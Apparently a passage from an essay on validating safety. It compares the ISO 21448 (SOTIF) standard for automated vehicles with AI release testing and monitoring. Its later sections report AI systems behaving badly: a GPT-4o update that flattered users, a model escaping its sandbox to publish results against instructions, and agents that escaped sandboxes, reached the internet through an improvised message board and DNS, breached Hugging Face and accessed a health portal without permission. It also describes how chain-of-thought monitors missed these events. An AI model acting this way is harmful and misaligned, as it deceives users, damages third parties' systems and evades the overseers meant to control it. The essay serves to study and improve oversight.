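Makers of automated vehicles have the same problem. An international standard for dealing with it, ISO 21448 (June 2022), concerns the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It covers cases where nothing in the vehicle has broken but its design or sensors are inadequate for the situation. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) give the example of a truck carrying sheets of ice. A car behind it may struggle to detect the ice and so fail to leave more space, and its specified evasive manoeuvre may be inadequate if the ice falls.

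The standard sorts scenarios into four classes by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The aim is to make the class of unknown hazardous scenarios as small as possible (*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, 2023). Manufacturers must evaluate the known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough (*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, 2024).

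They also have to say in advance what risk would be acceptable. After release, they must monitor vehicles on the road, partly to check how accurate the original risk estimate was, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). A chatbot company could usefully adopt both requirements. If it estimated before release that its monitor would miss at most 100 harmful conversations a day, a later audit could prove that estimate wrong.

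The standard requires a "sufficiently small" likelihood of meeting an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour. It gives no number but suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. For very rare events, testing alone may not be practical. Civil aviation, according to Putze and colleagues, requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion hours. To demonstrate that rate for cars by the rule of three, a manufacturer would need three billion hours of driving without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would take about 34 years, and any software update that changed how the cars behave would raise doubt about whether the earlier hours still counted.

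*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) accepts that driven kilometres or simulations may not be enough in some situations, and recommends analysing the system to find the conditions that would trigger a failure. This can turn unknown scenarios into known ones, but it doesn't measure how many remain, and the paper leaves a quantitative argument about residual risk to future work. How rare a condition is can also depend on the scenario. For example, ice rarely falls from trucks in summer, so a million kilometres of summer driving would provide almost no evidence about that hazard.

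Putze and colleagues have a more basic objection to the standard. The standard defines a hazard as something caused by hazardous behaviour, but it never defines hazardous behaviour and explains it in diagrams that refer back to hazards. As a result, even "risk" and "SOTIF" lack clear definitions. They propose starting from harm, then defining a hazard as a potential source of harm and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. Clear definitions matter because nobody can estimate how often an event happens without deciding what counts as one. The company's reviewers would have the same difficulty if nobody had told them what "harmful" meant.

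### A sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's checks.

The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users had tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results. Over the next two days, staff monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's instructions that night and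 began restoring the previous version the next day.

Sycophancy was a foreseen risk. OpenAI's staff had discussed it for some time, and the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but the release tests did not check for it.

The trial with users is an example of reviewers not recognising a failure. People often enjoy agreement, so they may well give a flattering reply a thumbs-up. The update had also introduced a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks helped to cause the problem. The trial judged the result by the same kind of ratings, so it was not an independent check. A larger trial would have given a more precise result but would have been no better at revealing the flattery. The expert testers were closer to the truth, although they had no score to support their impression.

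Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and that behavioural problems could block a release, even if the evidence for them was qualitative. It also planned to offer some updates to volunteers first.

A limited release reduces the damage from failures that earlier tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model was told to post its results only on Slack, but it followed a benchmark's instructions to publish them on GitHub, and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox (the isolated environment where it ran) to do so. Existing evaluations had not captured this kind of persistence. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence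 of actions, since each step could look acceptable on its own. But a limited release is a small sample, so rare failures will probably not show up until later.

### Agents that no monitor was watching

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI had invested heavily in chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning as it works. These monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but they did not run on these evaluations, so their recall there was zero, however well they performed elsewhere. A random audit would have had the same gap if OpenAI had sampled only from monitored activity.

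An internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, but the evaluation continued. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the managers who handled it did not realise how important the message board was. They rebuilt the affected system, and the agents found new ways out within days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about unusual use of credentials on 19 July, and its investigators linked it to the attack the following day.

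OpenAI has since made chain-of-thought monitoring compulsory when its more capable models use tools in training or evaluation. Severe alerts now page staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company has also replayed the incident with an expanded monitoring system, in which activation probes screen for suspicious patterns and other models then review the agent's reasoning and actions. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

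The replay is a useful check that the repair works, but it tested only known kinds of failure, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' recall for these types of behaviour.

An incident on 20 September was a better test. An agent in training reached a public chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, which OpenAI's network restrictions had failed to block. The monitor raised an alert within about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The route was new, but by then the monitors were looking for agents that escaped to the internet. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, reports that OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. The company then searched for similar cases and found some that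 the monitor had rated less severely than expected. Some alerts had been misread because an agent had failed to get the information it was seeking, which was taken to mean that it had not escaped. OpenAI then added two independent blocks, either of which should prevent this kind of access.

People have also found failures by searching past activity that no alarm revealed at the time. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public medicine spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, nearly eight weeks later, while reviewing its models' activity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that independent researchers identified more sites where agents apparently built by OpenAI had acted without permission. An estimate of missing mass based on the incidents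 known in early August would have left out the Australian case, and people have found more incidents as they have searched harder.
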